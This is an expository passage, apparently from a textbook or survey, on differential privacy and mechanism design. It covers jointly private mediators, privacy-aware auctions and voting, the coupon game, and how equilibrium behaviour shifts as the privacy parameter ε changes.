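A price is the same for everybody, but a mediator gives each player separate advice, and good advice depends on the player's type. Suppose a training provider offers each employee a place on one of two courses, interview practice or management. Employees looking for another job want interview practice, and the others want management. If the full list of places is ε-differentially private, the provider can't reliably give Bea the right course. A rule that is equally accurate for both types gives her the right course with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1.

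In *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 1)*, Roth (2014) explains that the same is true of advice in any game. A differentially private mediator would have to give Bea almost the same advice whatever her type, and that advice could be her best reply only if her type hardly mattered to her.

Joint differential privacy avoids the problem by leaving out each player's own output. Let M be a rule that gives each player an output, and let M(x)₋ᵢ be the outputs it gives to everyone except player i when the players' data are x. M is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every player i, every x and x′ that differ only in i's data, and every set S of possible outputs to the others,

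P(M(x)₋ᵢ in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′)₋ᵢ in S).

As with ordinary differential privacy, a looser version adds a small δ to the right-hand side.

If both courses have room for everyone, the provider can give every employee the course they ask for. This meets the definition with ε = 0, because nobody else's place depends on Bea's type. Her colleagues learn nothing about her from their own places, even if they all compare notes. But a colleague who sees her walk into interview practice learns her type. The definition limits what the others can infer from their own outputs, and it doesn't hide what Bea does afterwards.

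### The billboard lemma

When places are scarce, one person's place depends on what others want, and the provider has to hide this dependence. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) gives a general method called the billboard model. The operator computes a differentially private signal and posts it publicly. Each player then works out their own output from the signal and their own data. By the billboard lemma, the result is jointly differentially private with the same ε as the signal.

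To prove it, take any player, say Bea, and any set S of outputs that the others might end up with. The others' outputs depend only on the signal and their own data, so changing Bea's data doesn't change which signals lead to an output in S. Because the signal is differentially private, the probability of getting one of those signals, and therefore the probability of S, changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

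Hsu and colleagues use the lemma to allocate goods. There are n people and several types of good, with s identical copies of each type. Each person wants one good and values each type between 0 and 1. The operator simulates an auction in which people take turns bidding for the good that offers them the most value above its price, and the price of a good rises a little after every s bids on it. A person holds a good until it has received s more bids. The prices are used only to find the allocation, and nobody pays them.

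Each price depends only on how many bids the good has received, so the operator posts noisy running counts of the bids on each good. Anyone can then use the price history to work out which good they would have ended up with. Adding fresh noise to every running count would take far too much noise, because an early bid affects all the later counts. Roth describes a better way, which adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on consecutive steps and builds each running count from those blocks. Over 1,000 steps, a bid affects at most ten block totals, and each count needs at most ten of them.

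The noise can lead too many people to think they hold the same good, so the operator keeps some copies in reserve. It also stops the auction when only a few people are still bidding, which limits how many bids any one person makes and therefore how much noise is needed to hide them. The total value of the allocation falls short of the maximum by at most αn if s is at least about 1/(α³ε), apart from logarithmic factors. If s is below about 1/√α, no jointly private method can achieve this, because a person who takes one of very few copies noticeably changes what is left for the others. Hsu and colleagues give up some incentive guarantees in return for the better allocation.

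Joint privacy does not by itself limit the gain from lying, because Bea's own output may respond to her lie in any way. The gain is small only if her honest output is close to the best she could choose, given the signal. A call auction, which collects buy and sell orders and executes them all at one price, can have this property. Suppose the operator picks the price in a differentially private way and posts it. A buyer who would pay up to $52 wants to trade at $50 but not at $53, and an honest order does that. A false order could help the buyer only by moving the price, which it can barely do. The noise in the price leaves the numbers of buyers and sellers slightly unequal, so someone has to take the leftover orders.

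### Mediators in large games

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) apply the same idea to mediators in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*. Their mediator collects players' types, computes an equilibrium of the resulting game, and advises each player on their part in it. It can't make payments or force anyone to follow the advice, and it needs no prior over types. They call a mediator strong if it can verify types, so players can opt out but can't lie, and weak if players can also lie. Verification is sometimes realistic. An organ exchange, for example, can test blood types.

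They assume the game is large, meaning that a change in one player's action changes any other player's payoff by at most a small number λ, typically about 1/n. A player's own action may still have a large effect on their own payoff.

Even in a large game, where each player's action barely affects the others, a player may gain by lying to a mediator, because one report can change what the mediator tells everyone to do. Suppose 1,000 employees choose among three cafés, and each cares mainly about how many colleagues are there. Everyone going to the same café is then an equilibrium, whichever café it is. A mediator asks for favourites and sends everyone to the most popular café. The first two cafés have 400 votes each, and Bea's favourite has 200, including hers. Bea can break the tie by naming whichever of the first two she prefers, which sends all 1,000 people there.

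A jointly private mediator can't respond to one report like this. Suppose the mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private and computes an approximate Nash equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than η by deviating, except with a probability of at most β. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, no player can then gain more than

η + ε + δ + β

by declining to use the mediator, lying to it or ignoring its advice, provided that the others are honest and follow theirs. This is an approximate ex post equilibrium.

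The proof compares Bea with an imaginary player who sees everybody else's moves and picks the best reply. If Bea reports honestly and follows the advice, she does at most η worse than that player, because the advice is an approximate equilibrium. If she lies, the probabilities of the others' moves change by a factor of at most e^ε, so the imaginary player gains at most ε from the lie, and Bea can do no better than that player. The δ and β terms account for rare failures.

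### Why a weak mediator needs a Nash equilibrium

A weak mediator that computes a correlated equilibrium may give players a reason to lie, even if it is perfectly private. In an example adapted from Kearns and colleagues, Carl and Dana each choose between the beach and the mountains. Carl doesn't care where he goes. Dana gets 1/2 for going to the beach. She gets another 1 for being where Carl is if she is sociable, or where he isn't if she is unsociable. The mediator picks Carl's destination by tossing a coin. It tells a sociable Dana to go to the beach, and it tells an unsociable Dana to go wherever Carl isn't going.

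Carl's advice doesn't depend on Dana's report, and following the advice is an equilibrium for either type. If Dana is sociable and honest, she goes to the beach and gets 1/2 for being there plus a half chance of Carl's company, for a total of 1. But she can claim to be unsociable, learn where Carl isn't going, and go to the other place. She then always meets him and is at the beach half the time, which gives her 5/4. Lying helps her only by getting her more informative advice.

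A strong mediator would prevent this lie by checking her type. Kearns and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria only for strong mediators and Nash equilibria for weak ones.

### How the mediator finds an equilibrium

For weak mediators, Kearns and colleagues consider congestion games, such as traffic, in which a player's costs depend on how many people use the same roads. The mediator starts with arbitrary routes and simulates the drivers in turn, moving a driver to a better route if noisy traffic counts suggest that this would lower the driver's cost by more than a threshold α. When no such moves remain, it advises the drivers to take the resulting routes. The advice is jointly private by the billboard lemma, because each driver could work out their own route from the noisy counts and their own type.

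Once the mediator has moved Bea to her best route, many other drivers must move before another switch could save her as much as α. If there are n drivers and m roads, and one driver changes the cost of a road by at most 1/n, the mediator moves Bea at most 4m²/α² times. For two roads and α = 0.2, this is 400 times, whether there are 10,000 drivers or ten million. The noise that hides her moves therefore hardly grows with the number of drivers, and its effect on anyone's estimated costs shrinks.

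This method can't be used for large games in general, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute a Nash equilibrium in them, even without privacy. Kearns and colleagues instead simulate players who learn. Over many rounds, each simulated player shifts probability towards the actions that would have done well, and their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The mediator adds noise to each player's record of how well each action would have done, so Bea's type affects the others only through these noisy records. More rounds bring play closer to equilibrium but also reveal more, so each round needs more noise.

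### How fast the gain from deviating shrinks

If each player has k actions, the error η of the computed equilibrium is about k/(ε√n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A smaller ε reduces the gain from influencing the others but makes the advice worse. The sum ε + k/(ε√n) reaches its minimum of 2√k / n^(1/4) when ε = √k / n^(1/4). With two actions, this minimum is 0.28 for 10,000 players, 0.09 for a million and 0.03 for 100 million. Halving it takes about 16 times as many players. The omitted factors would make the guarantees weaker.

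Kearns and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed ε, no jointly private algorithm can always compute an equilibrium with an error much below 1/√(n log n), even if each player has only two actions. To prove this, they add players to a game whose equilibrium actions reveal how many members of various groups hold a certain secret. If the equilibrium were too exact, these counts would be accurate enough to reconstruct nearly everyone's secret, which differential privacy rules out. A much more exact mediator would therefore need a different method or a more restricted class of games.

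No mediator can make honesty exactly optimal in every large game. Suppose Carl strongly prefers either the beach or the mountains. Dana gets a tiny bonus for being where Carl is, and Carl suffers a tiny loss if she joins him. In the only exact equilibrium, Carl goes to the place he prefers and Dana goes there too. A mediator that always produced this equilibrium would give Carl a reason to lie about his preference, because the lie would send Dana to the other place.

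The designer also cannot choose which equilibrium the players reach. Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, remove this restriction for games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and d summary figures about everyone's actions. Investors, for example, may care about the balance of buyers and sellers for each stock, which sets its price, but not about who is buying. The mediator can look for an equilibrium that nearly maximizes any goal that is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Its running time grows exponentially with d, so it is practical only when d is small.

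| Source | Games | Can players lie to the mediator? | Equilibrium | Possible gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | Any large game | No | Correlated | About √k / n^(1/4) |
| Kearns and colleagues | Large congestion games with m roads | Yes | Nash | About m^(3/4) / n^(1/4) |
| Cummings and colleagues | Large games with d summary figures | Yes | Nash, chosen by the designer | About √d / n^(1/3) |

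The last column assumes that one player's influence on another's payoff is about 1/n, and it omits constants and logarithmic factors.

### When joint privacy is too strict

Even joint privacy is too strong a requirement for barter. Suppose each person brings one item and nobody may end up with something they like less than what they brought. If Dana leaves with Bea's item, Bea must have liked some other item at least as much as her own. The other traders can learn this by comparing what they received, since one of them has Bea's item.

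*Private Pareto Optimal Exchange* (2014), motivated by kidney exchange, shows that no jointly private rule for exchange markets can come close to an efficient result. It proposes marginal differential privacy, which requires that what any single other player receives be differentially private in Bea's data. Under this definition, a market can approach efficiency as it grows. But the protection holds only if the other players don't pool what they know, which is a serious limitation in kidney exchange because one hospital may treat several of the patients.

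### Finding an equilibrium without a mediator

All these mediators see everybody's type and add the noise themselves, so players must trust them to keep the types private and to add the noise correctly. Secure computation could spread a mediator's work among the players, as it did for the game of chicken. In another line of research, players look for the equilibrium themselves by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network.

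Meng and Ma (2026), in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, study games in which a player's costs depend on their own decision and the average of everyone's. Each player estimates the average and updates the estimate as messages arrive. To hide their costs, players randomize the content and timing of their messages. They round each estimate up or down at random to a point on a grid, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded value equals the estimate on average. If the grid points are ten apart, for example, they send an estimate of 13 as 10 with probability 0.7 and as 20 with probability 0.3. They also decide at random whether to send a message, and are more likely to send one if the estimate has changed a lot since their last message.

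The guarantee is (0, δ)-differential privacy, so the protection depends entirely on how small δ is. In earlier schemes that relied on random rounding, δ rose to 1 over infinitely many iterations, which is no protection. Meng and Ma keep δ below 1 while the players still converge to the exact equilibrium. Exact convergence and privacy are compatible here because the guarantee covers only changes to a player's costs that leave the player's behaviour near the equilibrium unchanged. Others can still learn whatever the equilibrium itself reveals.

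Meng and Ma's method needs no mediator, but it also assumes that players run the algorithm as written. Kearns and colleagues instead trust a mediator and limit what a player can gain by lying.

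## Players whose payoffs depend on what others learn

The limits on how much a player can gain by lying to a differentially private mechanism count only her payoff from the outcome. Bea may also care what the outcome reveals about her. She might then lie even if honesty is a dominant strategy when only the outcome counts, because honesty may gain her almost nothing while a lie hides her type a little better. David Xiao gave an example of this in 2011.

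To predict what such players do, theorists subtract a penalty for lost privacy from the payoff. McGrew and colleagues did this for players who mind only if others learn their input with certainty. *Take it or Leave it* (2012) lists four later proposals in which partial exposure also lowers the payoff.

### A price per unit of ε

Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, set the cost at v × ε, where v differs between people. They justify this by how the use of someone's data might affect their future. Suppose Bea values her expected future at $50,000. By the argument that limits the gain from lying, an analyst who uses her data with ε = 0.1 can change that value by at most (e^0.1 − 1) × $50,000, or about $5,260. For small ε, this bound is close to ε × $50,000, so v is the value she puts on her expected future.

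In their model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have some medical condition. A hospital already holds the true answers, so people can lie only about v. Ghosh and Roth prove that an accurate estimate requires buying a little privacy from nearly everybody, and they design auctions for doing so. Suppose the analyst wants data from 900 of 1,000 people at ε = 0.01 each. The auction picks the 900 people with the lowest reported v and pays each the 901st person's reported cost. If that person reports a v of $500, each of the 900 gets 0.01 × $500 = $5, and the analyst pays $4,500 in total. The estimate is then within about 160 of the true number at least two thirds of the time.

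Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because nobody's report affects their own price. Overstating v can only lose a seller a profitable sale, and understating it can only cause a sale at a loss.

However, v may itself be sensitive. If Bea doubles her price after visiting an oncologist, the increase reveals information about her health. Ghosh and Roth show that if v can be arbitrarily large, no auction can compensate people for this leak as well. Any estimate more useful than always answering n/2 needs ε values that add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, so if everyone's v is at least $1 million, the analyst must pay at least about $288,000. Under differential privacy, a payment that is impossible for one set of valuations is impossible for every set, so the analyst must pay at least this much even when everyone's v is small. Repeating the argument with larger values of v rules out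 any finite payment. Capping v avoids the problem, but people above the cap stay out, which biases the sample.

The argument about Bea's future shows that her loss is at most about v × ε. The model's weak point is that it assumes her loss equals this bound.

### Average information

Xiao proposed reducing a player's payoff by v times the mutual information between the player's type and the outcome, which is the average fall in an observer's uncertainty about the type. Mutual information can be far below ε. If Bea answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and Abe's prior is one half, her answer reveals 0.19 bits on average, while ε is ln 3, or 1.58 bits.

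Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object to Xiao's measure with an example. Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and he is equally likely to prefer either. An honest answer reveals 1 bit, while naming a bread by coin toss reveals nothing and so has a privacy cost of zero under the measure. Yet Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases. If she doesn't know which strategy Bob uses, she draws the same conclusions from the same answers, so it is odd that the measure assigns one strategy a higher privacy cost.

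*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) adds that mutual information treats all bits alike, although Bea would rather reveal the last digit of her salary than the first. Mutual information also requires a prior over her type, which she already knows. Xiao later replaced mutual information with a measure that needs no prior.

### A ceiling instead of a price

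Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky keep v × ε, but only as an upper limit on a player's privacy cost. The actual cost can be as low as zero, and the designer needn't know it. This assumption is weaker, but a designer who knows only the upper limit can't count on the privacy cost to discourage lying, and so must reward honesty some other way.

In the main example, a publisher asks readers which of its magazines they like best, secretly sends each reader a copy of the one they name, and announces a winner chosen by the exponential mechanism. Suppose getting the wrong magazine costs Bea $2 and her privacy value v is $20. Lying reduces her privacy loss by at most $20 × ε, so she is honest if ε is below 0.1.

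The publisher can make readers with a higher v honest by reducing ε, which is easier with more readers. With 10,000 readers and two magazines, ε = 0.01 makes everyone with a v below $200 honest, and the chance that the announced winner trails by more than 1,000 votes, or 10% of the readers, is under 1%. With a million readers, ε = 0.001 makes everyone with a v below $2,000 honest, and the chance that the winner trails by more than 10,000 votes, or 1% of the readers, is also under 1%. Readers above the threshold may lie, but differential privacy still protects both their v and their choice of magazine.

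For other decisions, Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky adapt the earlier remedy of occasionally picking an option at random and holding players to their reports. In the film example, picking the price at random 2% of the time was enough to keep buyers honest at ε = 0.001 if they cared only about the film. If buyers may also lose up to $6 per unit of ε, the paper's condition for honesty requires ε = 0.0001.

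### A cost for each outcome

All voters in an election share one result. Suppose Bea is one of 1,001 voters, and the others split 600 to 400 in favour of candidate A. A trusted official adds noise to A's lead and announces only the winner, with ε = 0.2. Bea's vote decides the result about once in five billion such elections. If lying could save her even a millionth of v × ε, that saving would outweigh what she gains from her chance of deciding the result.

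Chen, Chong and colleagues show that she will still vote honestly if her privacy cost depends on the outcome that actually occurs. They assume that the cost of an outcome is small when it would have been nearly as likely however she voted. The cost of "A wins" is therefore small, because A is almost certain to win whatever she does. "B wins" is up to e^0.2 times as likely if she votes for B, so it reveals more about her vote, but it almost never happens. Her expected privacy cost therefore shrinks along with her influence on the outcome.

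The proof fixes the noise and compares her two possible votes. If both lead to the same winner, her privacy payoff is also the same, so a lie gains her nothing. If the winner changes, her honest vote is what elects her candidate. Let F be the largest absolute value her privacy payoff can take at this ε. A lie then improves that payoff by at most 2F, so she is honest if her candidate's victory is worth at least 2F to her. If F is v × ε and the victory is worth 1 to her, this condition holds for v up to 2.5. On average, the announced winner has at most about two fewer supporters than the true winner, however many people vote.

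Chen, Chong and colleagues obtain similar results for choosing the site of a bus stop and for more general decisions with payments. In their model, players may welcome disclosure, for instance when it is flattering. Any mechanism that is truthful under all the costs their model allows is also truthful under Xiao's original measure.

They raise several objections to their own model. A small shift in beliefs can have a large effect, as when a job candidate drops one place in a ranking and isn't hired. Bea's promotion is similar, since Abe's estimate only had to pass one half. They reply that candidates seldom know where the threshold lies, so from a candidate's point of view a small shift in beliefs is a small change in the chance of rejection. The model also ignores what other people's votes reveal about a voter. If an observer knows that everybody in a precinct votes the same way, the result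 reveals how each of them voted.

### The coupon game with a built-in cost

All four proposals assume a privacy cost without explaining where it comes from. In Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan's coupon game, the cost arises from what another player does, so it can be compared with an assumed one. Suppose Bea, the car insurer's customer, either has poor eyesight or likes to drive fast. She asks for the eyewear coupon or the race ticket, and the one that doesn't suit her type is worth nothing to her.

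First suppose that the insurer does nothing with the information and Bea simply dislikes revealing it. Before learning her type, she chooses, for each type, the probability of asking for the coupon she wants. Her cost is v × ln X, where X is the largest ratio between the two types' probabilities of making the same request. This is Ghosh and Roth's cost, with ln X as the ε of her own behaviour.

For any strategy that reveals something, it turns out that she does best either to use the same probability p for both types or to give up and always ask for the same coupon. In the first case X is p/(1 − p). Let Y be the average value of getting the right coupon, weighted by the prior probabilities of the types. Her expected payoff is

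Y × p − v × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Its slope is Y − v/(p(1 − p)), which is zero when p(1 − p) = v/Y. This equation has two solutions, and the larger one gives the maximum:

p* = ½ (1 + √(1 − 4v/Y)).

This is randomized response. If Y = 10 and v = 1, p* is about 0.89, ε is about 2.1, and her payoff is 6.8. If the types are equally likely and each coupon is worth 10, always asking for the same one would give her only 5. But if the eyewear accounts for 8 of the 10, she does better by asking for it whatever her type, which gets her 8 and reveals nothing.

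The result depends on Bea committing to a plan before she knows her type. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan also treat the two types as separate players, each of whom chooses after learning her type. Both still lose v × ln X, and one type's choice affects the other's loss. With coupons worth 10 and v = 1, any common p from 0.90 to 0.99995 is then an equilibrium, so ε can be anything from 2.2 to 10. Both types asking for the same coupon is also an equilibrium.

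### When the insurer acts on what it infers

In the other versions, Bea has no built-in dislike of disclosure, but the insurer sets her price based on her request. Suppose 70% of customers have poor eyesight and 30% are fast drivers.

In the first version, the insurer states a probability x that Bea is a fast driver. Bea pays 4x − 2x² if she is one and 2 − 2x² if she isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning the insurer earns most on average by stating its true belief. If each type values its coupon at 1.2, there is only one equilibrium, in which customers with poor eyesight ask for the eyewear 95% of the time and fast drivers ask for the race ticket only 44% of the time. After either request, the insurer is exactly 80% sure of the customer's type.

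Customers here choose requests that leave the insurer equally sure of their type whichever coupon they ask for, whereas randomized response makes each type equally likely to ask truthfully. The two coincide only when the types are equally common. The insurer learns more when the coupon is more valuable. If the coupon is worth less than 0.8, everyone asks for the eyewear and the insurer learns nothing. At 1.6 the insurer becomes 90% sure of a customer's type, and from 2 upwards everyone asks for the coupon they want.

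In the second version, the insurer guesses Bea's type, and she pays it 1 if it is right. At least one type now always asks for the same coupon, unless the two coupons are worth exactly the same. Suppose the race ticket is worth 0.50 to fast drivers. If the eyewear is worth 0.51 to customers with poor eyesight, everyone asks for eyewear, and ε is 0. If it is worth 0.49 to them, fast drivers always ask for the ticket, and customers with poor eyesight ask for it 43% of the time. Anyone who asks for eyewear then has poor eyesight, so no finite ε describes the customers' behaviour. In both cases the insurer guesses right 70% of the time, which it could have done without offering coupons.

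Randomness can reappear if customers value the coupons differently and the insurer doesn't know each customer's valuation. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both types. In equilibrium, customers who value their coupon above 0.30 ask for it, and the rest ask for the other one. Each customer's type and valuation determine the request, but to the insurer it looks like randomized response with a 70% chance of the truth and ε = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan suggest that the same rule explains why people tell a doctor about a condition they hide from everyone else.

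The third version lets the insurer decline to guess. Suppose the types are equally common, and the insurer earns 1 for a right guess and pays Bea 3 for a wrong one. Guessing is then worthwhile only if the insurer is more than 75% sure. If both coupons are worth the same amount and that amount is below 4, each type asks for the coupon it wants exactly 75% of the time, which leaves the insurer indifferent between guessing and declining.

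Both types still randomize if the coupons' values differ moderately, but exact randomized response also requires the prior and the payments to satisfy an equation. With these payments, the equation holds only if the types are equally common. If 60% of customers have poor eyesight, those customers ask for the eyewear 87.5% of the time, and fast drivers ask for the ticket 56% of the time. Outside a certain range of coupon values, at least one type is again predictable. For example, fast drivers always ask for the ticket if it is worth more than three times as much as the eyewear.

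### Reading ε as a price

If ε measured the privacy people give up in exchange for things they want, a better coupon should lead to a higher ε. The table gives a test of this for equally common types and coupons of equal value, with a built-in cost of v = 0.1.

| Value of the coupon | ε with built-in cost | ε with scoring rule | ε with guess or decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
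| 1 | 2.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 3.33 | No limit | 1.10 |
| 5 | 3.87 | No limit | No limit |

With a built-in cost, ε rises steadily with the coupon's value, and Bea never fully reveals her type. With a scoring rule, ε also rises, but she fully reveals her type once the coupon is worth more than the most she could lose. When the insurer can decline to guess, ε stays constant as the coupon's value rises, then jumps. The insurer guesses more often when the coupon is worth more, a quarter of the time at a value of 1 and three quarters at a value of 3, which keeps Bea indifferent between the two requests.

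Anyone who estimates how much people value privacy from how much they randomize could therefore be badly misled. A researcher who sees Bea tell the truth 75% of the time and applies the formula for the built-in cost, v = Y × p(1 − p), would get 0.19 for a coupon worth 1 and 0.56 for a coupon worth 3. But Bea would behave identically in both cases, because the payments that make her hide her type are the same.

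When a player has more than two types, fixing ε does not determine her behaviour. Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan compare two rules for a player with three types, 0, 1 and 2, at the same very small ε. One gives each of the three answers about a third of the time. The other adds noise to the type and rounds any out-of-range result to 0 or 2, whichever is nearer, so it answers 0 and 2 about half the time each and almost never 1. A player would presumably need quite different incentives to choose one rule than to choose the other.

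ε still limits the harm to her, but the coupon game undermines the prediction that she will act as if she were losing a fixed amount per unit of ε.

### Perception games

A player can also care what others conclude about them when nobody charges them for it. In Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's perception games, a player's payoff depends on their action and on what a third party concludes from it. The scoring-rule version of the coupon game has the same mathematical form, because the insurer states its true belief and Bea's payment is a function of that belief. She would behave the same way if the insurer charged nothing but its opinion bothered her as much as the payment does.

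Bea gains if the insurer mistakes her for the other type. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky's Alice chooses between a left-wing and a right-wing blog. She dislikes having her type exposed, whichever type she is, so she has nothing to gain by misleading the watcher.

This can leave Alice stuck with a bad outcome. Suppose exposure lowers her payoff by 3 instead of 1, while reading the blog she prefers still adds 1. If both types read the blog they prefer, each gets 1 − 3 = −2, and Alice would get −3 if she switched. Both types would do better if everyone read the left-wing blog, which would give left-wing readers 1 and right-wing readers 0. But no reader can bring that about alone, because the watcher interprets each choice based on what readers usually do.

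When the exposure cost is small, only the revealing equilibrium remains. If the cost is 0.5 and everyone reads the left-wing blog, a right-wing Alice gets 0, but she would get 0.5 by switching to the blog she likes, even if this exposed her. Both types can conceal their politics in equilibrium only if the cost is at least 1, while open reading is an equilibrium at any cost. A watcher who sees people reading openly therefore can't conclude that they don't mind being watched.

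## How behaviour changes when the privacy level changes

When a regulator or a firm changes the amount of noise protecting people's data, those people may act differently, so a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed can get even the direction of the effect wrong. *The Strange Case of Privacy in Equilibrium Models* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) shows this for a small market with a consumer, a seller and an advertiser. The consumer cares only about what the others do, so her payoff does not depend directly on ε.

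### A purchase that an advertiser partly sees

Suppose Dana is considering buying a camera that is worth v to her, a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The seller sets a price p, and Dana decides whether to buy. A card issuer then shows her an advertisement for a card with either a low or a high interest rate. Dana prefers the low-rate card whatever v is, and seeing its advertisement is worth 1 to her. The issuer wants to show the low-rate advertisement only to creditworthy people. People who value the camera more are more likely to be creditworthy, so the issuer would like to know whether Dana bought the camera.

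The issuer sees a signal, "bought" or "did not buy", which is correct with probability q. This is randomized response applied to her purchase, with ε = ln(q / (1 − q)), so q = 0.5 gives her full privacy and q = 1 gives her none.

Suppose the issuer shows the low-rate card after "bought" and the high-rate card after "did not buy". If Dana buys, she gains v − p and sees the better advertisement with probability q. If she doesn't, she still sees it with probability 1 − q. She therefore buys if

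v − p + q ≥ 1 − q, or v ≥ p − (2q − 1).

Buying raises her chance of the better advertisement by 2q − 1, so she will overpay for the camera by up to that amount.

If consumers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share 2q − p of them buy. The seller's revenue is p(2q − p), which is highest at p = q. At that price, consumers buy if their value is at least q − (2q − 1) = 1 − q. At q = 0.5 the price is 0.5 and half of consumers buy. At q = 1 the price is 1 and everyone buys, even people who have no use for a camera, because they would lose the better advertisement if they refused.

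### More noise, more information

Now suppose a consumer is creditworthy with probability v, so the issuer's prior is 0.5. At q = 1, the issuer sees "bought" for every consumer and learns nothing about who is creditworthy.

At q = 0.75, people with v above 0.25 buy. On average, buyers are creditworthy with probability 0.625 and non-buyers with probability 0.125. Of the people whose signal is "bought", 90% did buy, so the issuer's posterior is 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.575. After "did not buy" it is 0.375, so adding noise has made the signal more informative.

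| q | ε | Price | Posterior after "bought" | Posterior after "did not buy" | Information about type (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.546 | 0.450 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.026 |
| 1 | No limit | 1.00 | 0.500 | Never occurs | 0 |

As q rises, the signal tracks purchases more closely, but purchases reveal less about type because more people buy for the sake of the advertisement. The signal's information about type peaks at about 0.031 bits, near q = 0.82. If consumers ignored the advertisements, the price would stay at 0.5 and only those with v above 0.5 would buy. The signal would then carry 0.19 bits at q = 1, and noise would reduce that.

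These results are consistent with the theorems about differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much the signal can depend on the purchase, and at q = 0.75 that limit is a factor of 3. Type affects the signal only through the purchase, so the issuer's odds on type cannot change by more than a factor of 3 either. They start at 1 and move to 1.35 or 0.6, depending on the signal. At q = 1 there is no limit, yet the odds don't move at all. ε limits what the signal could reveal under any behaviour, and the consumers' strategies determine how much it does reveal. Post-processing still guarantees that extra noise cannot add information when strategies stay the same, but strategies differ between the rows of the table.

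### Who gains

The next table assumes that the issuer earns 1 for showing the right advertisement and 0 otherwise.

| q | Consumers' average payoff | Seller's revenue per consumer | Issuer's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.580 | 0.360 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.563 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% |

The seller wants no privacy, since both the price and the number of buyers rise with q. The issuer does best at an intermediate level of privacy, q ≈ 0.79, which differs from the level at which the signal carries the most information.

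Consumers in this example do best with full privacy, because their payoff, 1 − q + q²/2, falls as q rises. Cummings and colleagues write that consumers do best at q = 1, which contradicts their own welfare formula. The broader claim that consumers can benefit from less privacy holds for other distributions of values. Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that a few people value the camera very highly. The seller then charges 1 at every q. As long as the issuer acts on the signal, consumers' average payoff is 0.87 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. They gain because more of them get the better advertisement while the price stays the same.

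### Jumps and missing equilibria

The issuer acts on the signal only when it is accurate enough. It prefers to show the low-rate card when its estimate that a consumer is creditworthy exceeds a threshold, which depends on what it earns from each kind of customer. If the threshold is 0.45 and q is below 0.6, even someone whose signal is "did not buy" is likely enough to be creditworthy, so the issuer shows everyone the low-rate card. Consumers then buy the camera only if it is worth its price of 0.5 to them, and their average payoff is 1.125. Once q passes 0.6, the issuer chooses which card to show based on the signal, the camera's price rises to 0.6, and the average payoff drops to 0.58.

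With a threshold of 0.55, the jump goes in the opposite direction. Below q = 0.6 the issuer shows everybody the high-rate card, and consumers' average payoff is 0.125. From about q = 0.61 the issuer acts on the signal, and that average rises to 0.58. A small loss of privacy can therefore halve consumers' welfare or more than quadruple it, depending on the issuer's earnings.

With the 0.55 threshold, the model has no equilibrium when q is between 0.60 and 0.61 or above about 0.88. If the issuer acts on the signal, so many people buy that a "bought" signal no longer raises its estimate of creditworthiness to 0.55, and it does better to ignore the signal. If the issuer ignores the signal, people buy only because they want the camera, so the signal becomes informative again and the issuer does better to act on it. Cummings and colleagues consider only issuers that respond to each signal in a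 fixed way. If the issuer can randomize, an equilibrium exists again. At q = 1, for example, it can show the low-rate card to 80% of buyers. The price is then 0.9, people with v above 0.1 buy, and buyers are exactly 55% likely to be creditworthy, so the issuer is willing to randomize.

In other cases the same ε allows two equilibria, so a regulator who fixes ε does not determine which one occurs. Suppose q = 1, the better advertisement is worth only 0.5, everyone with v above 0.25 is creditworthy, and the issuer's threshold is 0.4. In one equilibrium the issuer chooses advertisements based on purchases, the price is 0.75, and exactly the creditworthy people buy. In the other the price is 0.5 and people with v above 0.5 buy. Half of the non-buyers are then creditworthy, which is above the threshold, so the issuer shows everyone the low-rate card. The average consumer payoff is 0.28 in the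 first equilibrium and 0.63 in the second.

### What the reversal depends on

The reversal needs an advertisement that is valuable compared with the camera. If it is worth w instead of 1, and the issuer's threshold is 0.5, the issuer is right with probability

½ + t(1 − t²w²)/4, where t = 2q − 1.

For w above about 0.58, the issuer is right most often at some q below 1. For smaller w, its accuracy keeps rising up to q = 1, so removing noise helps it. At w = 0.5, for instance, the issuer is right 62% of the time at q = 0.75 and 69% at q = 1.

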